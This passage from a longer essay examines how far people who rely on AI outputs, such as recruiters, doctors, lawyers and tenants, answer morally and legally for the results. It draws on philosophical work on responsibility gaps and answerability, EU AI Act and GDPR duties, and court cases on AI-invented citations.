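Rooksby replies that such dependence is ordinary. People assume that the building they work in will stay up, although engineers make mistakes and few people could check an engineer's calculations or question the engineer competently. This example lacks only time pressure, which is present in many other everyday situations. By van den Hoven's definition, Rooksby would be enslaved to her mechanic, the makers of her power tools and even her own glasses. If enslavement removed responsibility, people would be responsible for far less than they generally think.

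Van den Hoven could accept some of this. Most people do excuse a driver whose brakes fail a week after a competent garage passed them, but they do so because he had good reason to rely on the garage. Some users of intelligent systems have equally good reason to rely on them, and others do not. Calling all of them enslaved hides this difference. Van den Hoven also worried that when the expert is a machine, no responsible expert remains. Rooksby answers that faulty equipment has always raised this difficulty. Whether the maker is responsible depends on the circumstances.

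Rooksby also denies that users have to believe a system's output. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim (feeling that it is true) from accepting it (deciding to use it as a premise). Rooksby imagines an air traffic controller who sees a plane heading for a runway that the system shows as clear. The controller may believe what she sees and still accept the system's reading, because it is right far more often than she is. If a collision follows, she can say that it was rational to defer to the system, but not that the system compelled her to.

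The distinction matters because people can ask someone for the reasons behind a decision, but not behind a compulsion. The controller has reasons, possibly good ones. Users now more often have good reasons to follow a system than they did in 2009, since current models outperform many of them. The better a system's record, the more a user also needs to justify overriding it. Rooksby leaves open when a person should trust her own judgement over that of a more reliable system. Her reply also helps less with the Finnish letter, because the recruiter cannot check the output directly, as the controller can by looking at the runway. The recruiter can find only indirect evidence, such as a CV showing that the employer promoted this supposedly unpunctual planner twice.

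Rooksby also replies that a user who has to accept a piece of information may still have a choice about what to do with it. In an example she takes from van den Hoven, French police officers shot and killed the driver of a car that their computer wrongly listed as stolen.

Rooksby grants that the officers were enslaved with respect to the record, since they had no way to discover that it was false. But their ignorance excuses the shooting only if it meets a test she takes from the philosopher Ronald Milo, which requires that they could not reasonably have avoided the ignorance and that, given the ignorance, they could not have avoided the act. The officers may meet the first condition, but they do not meet the second, because the computer gave them information about the car and did not recommend any action. Rooksby assumes, without showing, that they could have done something less deadly.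 If so, they are answerable for the shooting, though not for believing the record. She treats whether they are to blame as a further question.

The false record explains why the officers took an interest in the car, but even if the car had been stolen, the theft alone would not have justified shooting the driver.

The same supposition helps in judging the recruiter. Even if the planner really had been late for work now and then, it might have been unfair to reject a strong applicant over one remark without asking about it. If so, the mistranslation does not excuse the recruiter. If the model had instead wrongly reported that the applicant lacked a certificate the law requires for the job, rejection would have been right given the information the recruiter had, and her defence would depend entirely on whether she should have doubted it.

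Users have less discretion as a system's outputs come closer to being decisions. Rooksby accepts that users have no real choice if they receive orders from a system and have no reasonable alternative. A ranking lies between a fact and an order because it combines facts with a view of what matters. A recruiter who follows a ranking hands over much of the discretion that the police officers kept.

### An unhurried chatbot user and a hurried clinician

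Van den Hoven's four conditions are still useful for comparing users, even if meeting all of them does not remove responsibility. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot whether she may stop paying rent until her landlord repairs the heating, with her next payment due in a week. A doctor on a night shift might have software that marks a patient's brain scan as free of bleeding. The patient seems to be having a stroke and needs a clot-dissolving drug quickly, but the drug could kill him if his brain is bleeding, and the doctor cannot reach a radiologist.

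| Condition | The tenant | The doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Inscrutability | Met: she cannot inspect the model | Met: she cannot inspect the software |
| Pressure | Not met: she can wait, pay as usual or ask an advice service | Met: delay harms the patient and no specialist is available |
| Error | Met: the chatbot may misstate the law or describe another country's | Met: the software may miss a small bleed |
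| Opacity | Partly met: she cannot trace the answer's origin but can look up the law | Largely met: she can compare the result only with the scan and the patient |

The tenant has a weaker excuse than the emergency doctor, even though she may well be the more dependent of the two. She may know no law at all, whereas the doctor can read a scan to some extent. But if she withholds the rent and had no right to, her ignorance of the law does not excuse her much, because she knew she was ignorant of it and had a week to find someone who could advise her.

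The doctor is close to the user van den Hoven had in mind. If she gives the drug and the patient bleeds, she can defend deferring to the software as rational if it has a good record on similar scans and she noticed nothing to contradict it. If the patient had symptoms that pointed to a bleed, she was in the position of the controller who saw the plane. Either way, part of her answer concerns what happened before that night, such as whether she had learnt what the software tends to miss and why the hospital had no radiologist on call.

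The recruiter is also under pressure, but from a noon deadline that somebody chose and could change, unlike the timing of a stroke. Rooksby observes that institutions create pressure unnecessarily.

### Who has to put the conditions right

Van den Hoven would make each user responsible for such conditions. Rooksby tests this idea on a man who lives alone with a dog and has to feed it. The man plans to take the bus to the butcher's every Saturday. Some of his meta-task duties are internal and concern his own abilities and plans, such as keeping his Saturdays free and knowing which bus to catch. Others are external, such as making sure that the shop will have chopped chicken livers if his plan depends on them. Even for this man, Rooksby finds external duties rather far-fetched unless they require only reasonable steps.

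In an organisation, external duties multiply. The recruiter would have to ensure that the model works, that the head of human resources chose sensible criteria, that the colleague who scans paper applications doesn't skip any pages, and that everyone these people depend on does their part.

Rooksby calls one difficulty the Demandingness Problem. An ordinary employee might notice that a system is based on a mistaken picture of the job, but she is unlikely to find programming errors, gaps in the testing or faults that emerge only when several systems interact. Even the designers cannot guarantee that there are no such faults. She could consult an expert, but then she would depend on an assessment that she could not evaluate either. It is also unclear what each employee would gain by commissioning her own check when the organisation could commission regular ones for everybody.

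Users also cannot trace where an error came from, because an information system contains what people put into it as well as what it generates. If a ranking places everyone over fifty near the bottom, the recruiter cannot tell whether the model produced this pattern or a manager wrote it into the instructions. If she had to guarantee the quality of her information, she would have to investigate her superiors for deliberate distortion, which is a lot to ask of a junior employee.

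Rooksby therefore assigns the duty to the group first. When people agree on a joint task and one of them cannot do his part, the others together have to make up for it, but no particular person has to until they decide who. They can appoint supervisors or pay for an independent assessment, and once they have, individuals need not repeat that work. She admits that this may leave no obvious person to answer for a disaster.

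Rooksby's account fits a group of equals, and she concedes that it is less plausible where only some members make the decisions. Most employers are organised that way. Hierarchy strengthens the case against burdening the recruiter, because the people who choose the software and set the deadlines are the ones who can change them. But it also makes it less certain that anyone will. Rooksby wants employers to provide time and training for any supervisory duties they assign, and channels for raising concerns, such as an internal ombudsman or anonymous complaints. She also points out that most people do not work under extreme pressure all day. The recruiter can think about the tool's oddities on a quiet afternoon and report them. The recruiter still has a duty to stay competent and to speak up, but does not have to guarantee the system.

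The tenant has no group to share the work with, so, like the man with the dog, she has to take any reasonable steps herself. The chatbot's developer also has duties, but does not know that she is about to stop paying her rent.

### The rule on knowing use

Rule 3 of *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts: The Rules* reads, "People who knowingly use a particular computing artifact are morally responsible for that use." Computer ethicists began this collaborative document in March 2010, and more than fifty people from nine countries had signed it when Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012) published its twenty-seventh version in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*.

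Grodzinsky and colleagues apply the rule to an episode from 2010 involving software that floods a website with messages until nobody else can reach it. Attackers usually install such software secretly on other people's computers, and under Rule 3 the owners are not responsible for the damage. But when financial companies cut ties with WikiLeaks, some of its supporters installed the software deliberately and let the organisers direct the attack. These supporters were responsible, although they had given up control of what their computers did. By the same reasoning, someone who lets an agent handle her correspondence unsupervised cannot avoid responsibility on the grounds that she did not write the messages.

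The rule is less clear about what a user has to know. A supplier may add a language model to the recruiter's usual software without announcing it, so she doesn't know she is using one. Or she may know about the model but not that it tends to omit certificates. The rule is harsh if users only have to know that they are using the system, but requiring them to know about the particular fault rewards people who avoid finding out.

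Rule 2 of the document also makes people answerable for an artifact's effects to the degree that they could reasonably have foreseen them. Rule 4 requires a reasonable effort to consider the people, customs and regulations where the artifact is used, so a user cannot reduce her responsibility by taking no interest in them. Rule 5 forbids developers and promoters to deceive users about an artifact or its foreseeable effects. A recruiter whose supplier assured her that the summaries never omit anything has a better excuse than one who ignored a warning.

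The points above do not cover a user who knows what she is doing but has no say in it. If the recruiter's manager orders her to send interview invitations in ranked order, she uses the system knowingly but does not control who gets an interview. Responsibility traditionally requires both knowledge and control, so Rule 3 should also require control. Without it, she is responsible at most for complying when she could have objected.

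### The responsibility gap

On the traditional view, the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it behaves as its manual describes. If it does something the manual gives no reason to expect, such as failing to stop when he brakes, he lacks enough control to be responsible for the result, and the manufacturer may be responsible instead. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this approach fails for learning machines. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can in principle predict what such a machine will do, and it would be wrong to hold either responsible because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" (quoted in Oimann and Tollon, *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, 2025). The machine is not responsible either. Society could give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face cases in which no one is responsible for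 what they do.

Matthias is rather quick to conclude that people are not responsible for what they cannot predict. The recruiter can predict that some of the two hundred summaries will leave something out, even if she cannot predict which ones will omit a certificate. Similarly, a driver knows that children run into the road, though not when one will. A duty of care usually concerns a kind of harm, which people can foresee without foreseeing the particular instance. Matthias's argument is more convincing when a system causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect, or when those who did expect it could do nothing about it.

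*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Oimann and Tollon describe one way to defend the second claim, which is to treat some of these cases as accidents and the wish to punish somebody as misguided. This is right about blame, because if everyone took reasonable care, having nobody to blame is not in itself a problem. But the applicant with the Finnish reference may not want to punish anyone. She wants the company to explain why it turned her down and to look at her application again, and it could call the mistranslation an accident without doing either.

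Oimann and Tollon trace much of the dispute to an older disagreement about what responsibility is. Some philosophers think a person is responsible because she has capacities such as control and knowledge, and that resentment and blame at best track this. Others, following Peter Strawson, think the practice of holding one another responsible comes first and determines who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who held Strawson's view and also believed in the responsibility gap. On his view, a user's responsibility can grow as expectations change. For example, once people generally expect recruiters to open the CV behind a summary, an applicant can fittingly resent a recruiter who doesn't.

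In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), the philosopher Trystan Goetze suggests a response that does not require first proving who is responsible. Goetze compares developers and users to the parents of a child who has damaged something. The parents did not control the child and perhaps could not have known what would happen, but others expect them to apologise, explain and help put things right. Goetze asks the same of people whose professional roles tie them closely to a system, and adds that they should replace a system whose decisions nobody can explain. The comparison suits a bank or a developer better than an individual employee. A parent can discipline a child, but a recruiter cannot retrain the model or cancel its contract, although she can still apologise and reopen an application.

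### Answering without fault

Kiener goes further than Goetze and argues that such people are already responsible before they choose to take responsibility. He calls answerability without fault "strict moral answerability" and applies it to anyone who caused or contributed to a harm they had a duty to guard against. He assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI has some such duty, although its content varies with their role and skills. One of his examples is the duty to guard against hiring software that discriminates.

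Kiener builds on a point by the legal philosopher John Gardner, who observed that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a parent has reason to take her children to the beach today and does not, she has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Kiener's faultless lorry driver was trying to keep pedestrians safe and did not succeed. The next best thing he can do is acknowledge his part in the child's death, tell the family what care he took and assure them that he takes the death seriously. If he shrugged it off as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, his disrespect would wrong them again. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof.

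The answer can be brief, and "I did my best, but I failed" may be a large part of it. The recruiter would owe the applicant an admission that she relied on a translation she could not check, but not an explanation of how language models translate. Strict answerability differs from strict liability in law, under which a person may be punished or have to pay compensation however careful she was. A user who shows that she took due care has answered for the output and avoids blame.

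The philosopher David Shoemaker rejects answerability of this kind. In his view, people answer for what reflects their judgement. Either they still endorse their reason for acting, or it makes sense for them to look back at how they decided and change something. The faultless lorry driver endorses no reason to hit a pedestrian and has nothing to change. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses Shoemaker's further objection that answerability requires access to the reasons against one's conduct, which in turn requires an opportunity to respond to them in the situation itself. Someone who could not have foreseen the harm had no such opportunity.

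Kiener argues that the opportunity can come earlier, and Baum and colleagues adopt this view. The driver had no chance to react to the child, but he had the chance to maintain his brakes and keep his speed down. Taking precautions against a kind of harm is a way of responding to the reasons against causing it. Anyone with a duty to take precautions has therefore had the relevant opportunity, even if the particular accident was unforeseeable.

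Shoemaker could say that this makes the driver answerable for his precautions and not for the death. But the family is asking about the death, and the driver would reply by describing his precautions, so the two views lead to much the same conversation. For users, it matters more that Kiener's answer works only if they had a real opportunity to take precautions beforehand. If a company installs a ranking tool on Monday morning and wants a shortlist by noon, the recruiter has almost no such opportunity. It is then doubtful, for the reasons Rooksby gives, that she had much of a duty to take precautions, and the people who chose the tool and the timetable are answerable for more.

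Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent handles her correspondence and, over several weeks, declines a student's requests for supervision. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed the requests. In her answer, the head of the group might justify the refusals by showing that more urgent commitments rightly came first. She might instead excuse them by admitting that her instructions should have protected students but explaining that she could not reasonably have seen the omission. If she can do neither, she is open to blame. Since she cannot watch every message, Baum and colleagues judge her mainly by her normative agenda, the purposes, limits and escalation rules she set for the agent in advance. If her agenda was reasonable and the agent's technology failed to carry it out, the provider has to answer for the refusals.

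### Why several people can each answer in full

Kiener argues that more responsibility for the developer does not necessarily mean less for the user, and he gives the example of a self-driving car. Carol designed its software to speed the car up when the sensors detect a clear road, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. On a foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

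Carol and Dan each contributed to the whole crash, since it cannot be divided into her part and his. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who argued that the presence of another wrongdoer excuses nobody. Carol's actions do not change Dan's choice of tyres or his reasons for it. The size of a contribution may affect how strongly a person is obliged to answer and whom the victims should approach first, but a small contributor still has to answer. Rule 2 of The Rules likewise denies that responsibility for computing artifacts is a "zero-sum game".

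This applies only to people who contributed to the outcome. Someone whose faulty backup system would have caused the crash, but never came into operation, does not have to answer for it. Unlike answerability, compensation can be split between an employer and a developer. But the recruiter cannot clear herself by showing that the developer was careless, nor can her employer clear itself by showing that she approved the list.

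Kiener admits that this makes too many people responsible instead of too few. Demanding an answer from everyone who contributed is impractical, and picking out a few is arbitrary. The person nearest to the decision is the easiest to pick, and she can become a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. Baum and colleagues think the problem is manageable and comes down to deciding whom to ask in what order. A rejected applicant, for example, would usually do best to start with the employer, which can find out who did what and reopen the decision.

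### Less credit, but not less blame

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 that users of generative AI deserve less credit for good outputs than they would for equally good work of their own, but can still deserve full blame for bad ones.

A user can be to blame for a fault in an output even if she would deserve little credit for its merits. Credit for an achievement usually reflects the skill and effort a person put into it. If a recruiter makes a one-line request and a model writes an elegant report on the shortlisted applicants, she has shown little of either and deserves little credit for the writing. But if the report contains a made-up criminal conviction and she forwards it unread, she has failed to take the care she owed the applicant. She is to blame for that failure even though the model made the error, and it is no less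 serious because the report was easy to get.

A user of AI is in a similar position to an employee who forwards a colleague's report. The employee earns little praise if the report is good and some blame if it is plainly defective. AI puts people in this position more often, because a user can now produce far more text in a morning than she could have written herself, and she can be blamed for all of it.

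The asymmetry also varies with what the user does. A recruiter who supplies the criteria, rejects two drafts and spots the invented conviction deserves credit for her judgement, even though she did not write the sentences. If she misses an invented detail that no reasonable check would have exposed, she owes the applicant an answer but deserves little or no blame. Employers tend to overlook good judgement of this kind, because an error that someone caught does not appear in the final report. If they reward only the number of applications processed, careful users do the extra work of checking and receive nothing for it.

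### Questions about a particular user

How far someone answers for acting on an output depends on her situation, and it is possible to work this out by asking:

1. Did she contribute to the harm, and did her role require her to guard against harm of that kind? Unless both are true, she does not owe the answer that Kiener describes, though she may have other duties to help.
2. Did she know that she was relying on an intelligent system, and should she have known how it tends to fail? Training, warnings and earlier mistakes count against her. False assurances from a supplier count in her favour.
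3. Would her action have been right if the output had been true? If not, the error in the output does not excuse her.
4. How much time did she have, whom could she have asked, and who set the deadline? A user who could have waited has a weaker excuse than one who could not. If somebody else created the pressure needlessly, that person has to answer for it.
5. What evidence did she have against the output, and how did the system's record compare with her own? Deferring to a more reliable system is a good defence until something in plain view contradicts it.
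6. Could she have departed from the output, or changed the conditions beforehand? If she had no such power, she answers at most for staying silent when she could safely have objected.
7. What did she do once she learnt of the error? A recruiter who discovers the mistranslation on Friday and leaves the applicant rejected can no longer plead that she reads no Finnish.

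## What law, professional rules and product terms require of users

A user's moral responsibility for an output depends on what she knew and what she could have changed, but her legal duties depend more on her role. A lawyer who signs a court filing is personally responsible for it. EU law places most of the duties for the recruiter's ranking on her employer, and a tenant who asks a chatbot about her rent has almost no legal duties. The table shows the rules as of December 2026, assuming that the recruiter works in the EU and the lawyer in the United States. The doctor's present duties are much the same in both places.

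| User | What she must do now | What is still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Consider applicants herself, with real power to depart from the ranking, so that the company does not leave the decision to software | From 2 December 2027, employers must assign competent overseers to newly marketed ranking tools |
| Lawyer | Confirm before signing that every authority she cites exists and that she cites it accurately | Courts are adding their own rules, with no common date |
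| Doctor | Meet the ordinary standard of care, and be able to justify following or rejecting the software | From 2 August 2028, EU hospitals must assign competent overseers to newly marketed AI in many medical devices |
| Private user | Keep to the developer's terms and to the general law | Nothing under the AI Act |

### What the AI Act requires of employers

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software intended for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates, which is listed in Annex III.

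The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decline to use the system in a particular case, and stop it safely. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to check an output against the source material, such as a job applicant's CV. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two people must separately confirm a result before the deployer acts on it, with some exemptions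 for police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are subject to it. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator.

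"Authority" is the most useful word here for the recruiter. If her manager insists that she send invitations in ranked order, she has no authority over the ranking, and an employer who names her as its overseer has not complied. Article 26 places on the organisation much of what Rooksby thought it unreasonable to ask of an individual employee, and the recruiter has no separate duty under it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that employees who work under a company's instructions and control are not deployers in their own right. It is less clear who the deployer is when the recruiter uses a chatbot without her employer's knowledge.

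Neither article applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both. Its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, including hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they delayed the articles because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

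Some tools will stay exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. In 2029, a recruiter could therefore still be using a tool that Article 26 does not cover. Suppliers update language models often, so how long a tool stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

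The employer takes a different risk if its staff rank applicants with a general chatbot instead of the specialist software. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties, including the design duties in Article 14. Under the amended version, the original developer must help the new provider with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If it has, the company could owe a provider's duties for a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

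### The weaker duty of AI literacy

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and covers every AI system an organisation uses, whether high-risk or not. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of the harm it can do. The original article required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. In the amended article, the European Union requires them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

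The duty now concerns what the employer does rather than what staff end up knowing. If the recruiter's company offers a sensible course and she learns nothing from it, the company has probably complied. But the company must do something, and its measures must take account of the staff's experience, the context of use and the people on whom the organisation uses the system. For example, a video on writing better prompts would be a poor fit for a recruiter who turns down job applicants.

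The lawmakers justified the change by pointing to the burden on employers, especially small ones, and to reports that strict obligations did not suit every organisation. They cited no evidence on whether training improves anyone's judgement. Employers that use hiring software will have to assign competent overseers from December 2027, but until then they only have to support the learning of the people already doing the work.

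### Reviewed text, and users outside the Act

Article 50 contains the only provision in the AI Act that rewards an organisation for checking an output. Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as health, politics or consumer safety. They can leave the label off if a person has reviewed the text or it has been under editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission (2026) covers this exception in a section of its 20 July guidelines.

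The Commission counts a text as reviewed only if someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines its substance, not just its spelling. Editorial control requires a person with authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, for instance after checking its facts and sources. If the recruiter's company publishes a model-written article about accidents in warehouses, a safety specialist who tests its claims can bring it within the exception, but a communications officer who only tidies the sentences cannot. Breaches can cost up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

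This is a better definition of checking than most chatbot users receive, because it specifies what the reviewer must know and examine. Under the exception, however, readers of reviewed text lose the warning that a machine wrote it and have to trust that the review was as thorough as the Commission describes.

Article 50 does not require the recruiter to label her summaries, because they are not published. The Act does not cover the tenant, because the definition of a deployer in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes anyone using AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". The Commission applies this exclusion even to a person who makes deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) in a private capacity and spreads them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from the activity, such as a freelance translator or a paid influencer, is a deployer. Private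 users are still subject to other laws, including those on defamation and fraud, and the tenant still owes her rent if the chatbot was wrong.

### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already limits which decisions the recruiter's employer can leave to software. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the GDPR's preamble is online recruiting without human intervention.

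A company can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the company relies on contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve", because a token gesture does not count as human involvement. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must be meaningfully involved.

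The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A woman the court calls OQ was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

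The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how the score was calculated. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which a company can infringe even if nobody invokes the right.

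Suppose an outside supplier ranks the 200 applicants and the recruiter interviews only the top ten. The ranking then determines the outcome for the other 190, much as a low score did for OQ's loan application, and the recruiter's name on the rejection letters changes little. If she reads applications from all parts of the list and sometimes moves people up, the ranking is closer to advice. The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A record of how often she departed from the ranking, and why, would help her employer show that she made the decisions herself, although she should not overrule good rankings just to improve the record.

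The ruling is harder to apply when the employer runs the model itself, because no second company holds the explanation and the main issue is whether the employer's own decision was solely automated. Some regulators have still read the judgment broadly. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day the judgment came out, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions for others to make.

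Article 22 may still change. A separate package of amendments to the GDPR originally included a proposal to weaken it, but *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that the member states' first draft compromise left the proposal out. The member states have since agreed a negotiating position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, and talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own. The existing article applies until the talks finish.

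### Lawyers, doctors and the person who signs

Lawyers have the clearest personal duty to check AI output. The best-known judgment is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided on 22 June 2023. A man was suing an airline over an injury, and his two lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, the man's lawyers submitted what they presented as the judgments, which also came from ChatGPT. One of them had done the research, and the other had signed the brief without reading the cases it cited.

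Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure that what they file is accurate. The lawyer who had done the research said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. The judge still fined him, partly because the two lawyers stood by the citations after their opponents and the court had questioned them.

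Courts have since seen many more invented citations. Damien Charlotin's public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a party relied on content that an AI had made up. At the end of December 2025 it held about 712 decisions, around 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had roughly tripled to 2,184, with 1,492 of the cases in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI. The list cannot show how often lawyers make this mistake, because it includes people who represent themselves and omits false citations that nobody noticed and AI-assisted briefs that were accurate.

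Some courts now state this duty explicitly. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state rule that requires anyone submitting a filing to verify in it that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". It also cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools produced false content 17 to 33 per cent of the time, even though they looked up real documents before answering. Those figures predate today's models, but a lawyer who buys a specialist tool is still responsible for checking its output.

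The American Bar Association was more flexible in a 2024 ethics opinion. It advised that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a list of possible interview questions needs less checking than a brief.

It seems fair to hold lawyers to this, because a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, she is trained to read what she finds, and nobody can make her leave a doubtful case in the brief. The recruiter with a Finnish reference letter and a noon deadline had none of these advantages.

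Doctors have fewer specific rules. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Whether a response is appropriate depends largely on the ordinary law of negligence, under which a doctor must take the care that a competent colleague would have taken. That standard is hard to apply while competent colleagues still disagree about how far to trust the software. The doctor on the night shift should be able to explain from the scan and the patient's symptoms why she followed the software or rejected it, and should put her reasons in the notes.

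### What the developers' terms add

Private users encounter the duty to check outputs mostly in contracts that few of them read. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use required users to evaluate output for "accuracy and appropriateness for your use case", and to use human review "as appropriate" before using or sharing it. Anthropic's consumer terms that year advised users not to rely on outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy".

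Nobody could follow Anthropic's wording literally and still get much use out of the product. A user who knows no Finnish would have to find a Finnish speaker to check each translation, and would then hardly need the model. The wording makes more sense as an allocation of risk. If a user loses money because of a wrong answer, the developer can point out that it warned her.

OpenAI's terms also prohibited users from using output about a person for purposes that could have a legal or material impact on that person, such as employment decisions. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a personal ChatGPT account and rejects applicants based on the answer would break this rule, however carefully she checked the answer. Companies that buy access under a business contract have separate terms, so she should ask which apply to her. Under either contract, the user's obligations are owed only to the developer,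 so a rejected applicant cannot enforce them.

### Responsibility without authority

Several critics think that duties to oversee and check benefit organisations more than the people affected. The best-known version of this criticism is *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's metaphor, a person absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

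One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, and the operators took this to mean the valve was shut. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Elish argues that public accounts of both accidents dwelt on the operators' and pilots' mistakes and gave too little attention to designs that had prepared them badly.

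Elish's cases show how blame can shift to people who had little control, but they can't show how often this happens, because she chose them to illustrate the pattern. The lawyers in *Mata* were at the end of a chain but were not crumple zones, because they controlled what went into their brief. The recruiter with ninety seconds per application fits the description much better, because her signature makes it look as if a person considered each applicant when nobody had time to.

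David Woods, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, described a related problem in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). Many expert systems of the time gave the user a finished solution and left her responsible for the result. She could override it in theory, but the system gave her no help in working out an alternative, so in practice she could only accept or reject it. Woods called this a double bind between responsibility and authority, and warned that users would end up always accepting the machine's solution or always rejecting it. Current models are better in that the recruiter can ask for reasons, change the criteria and run the ranking again, but she still lacks authority if her employer's targets leave her no time to do so.

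On paper, Article 26 of the AI Act resolves the double bind by requiring employers to give overseers authority and support along with the task. Whether it works in practice depends on how regulators interpret "authority" and "support", since an employer can grant authority in a job description but set a quota that prevents overseers from using it.

Ben Green questions whether people can oversee algorithms effectively, even when they have the authority to do so. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. He found little evidence for the policies' assumption that people can do what is asked of them. In experiments, including some of Green's own, people who received advice from a risk assessment tool often made worse predictions than the tool alone and struggled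 to tell when it was wrong.

Green argues that the failure does harm beyond the missed errors. A promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, because the human seems to be a safeguard. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that human. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could review both the justification and the evidence before the system went into use.

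The AI Act falls short of this standard. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it doesn't require a test of whether they catch errors. It also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, which doesn't mean they can resist it. As systems become more reliable, a typical overseer adds less to their accuracy, which strengthens one part of Green's case, but her presence less often excuses a bad tool, which weakens another. Green was also writing about public bodies. A private employer has no electorate to consult, though it could show the evidence to its works council.

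### Institutional distrust and someone to question

Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable, since they may lack competence or have bad incentives. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he concludes that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers will fail. Democracies have long treated their officials this way, using regular elections, divided powers and judicial review because those in office may not be wise or honest.

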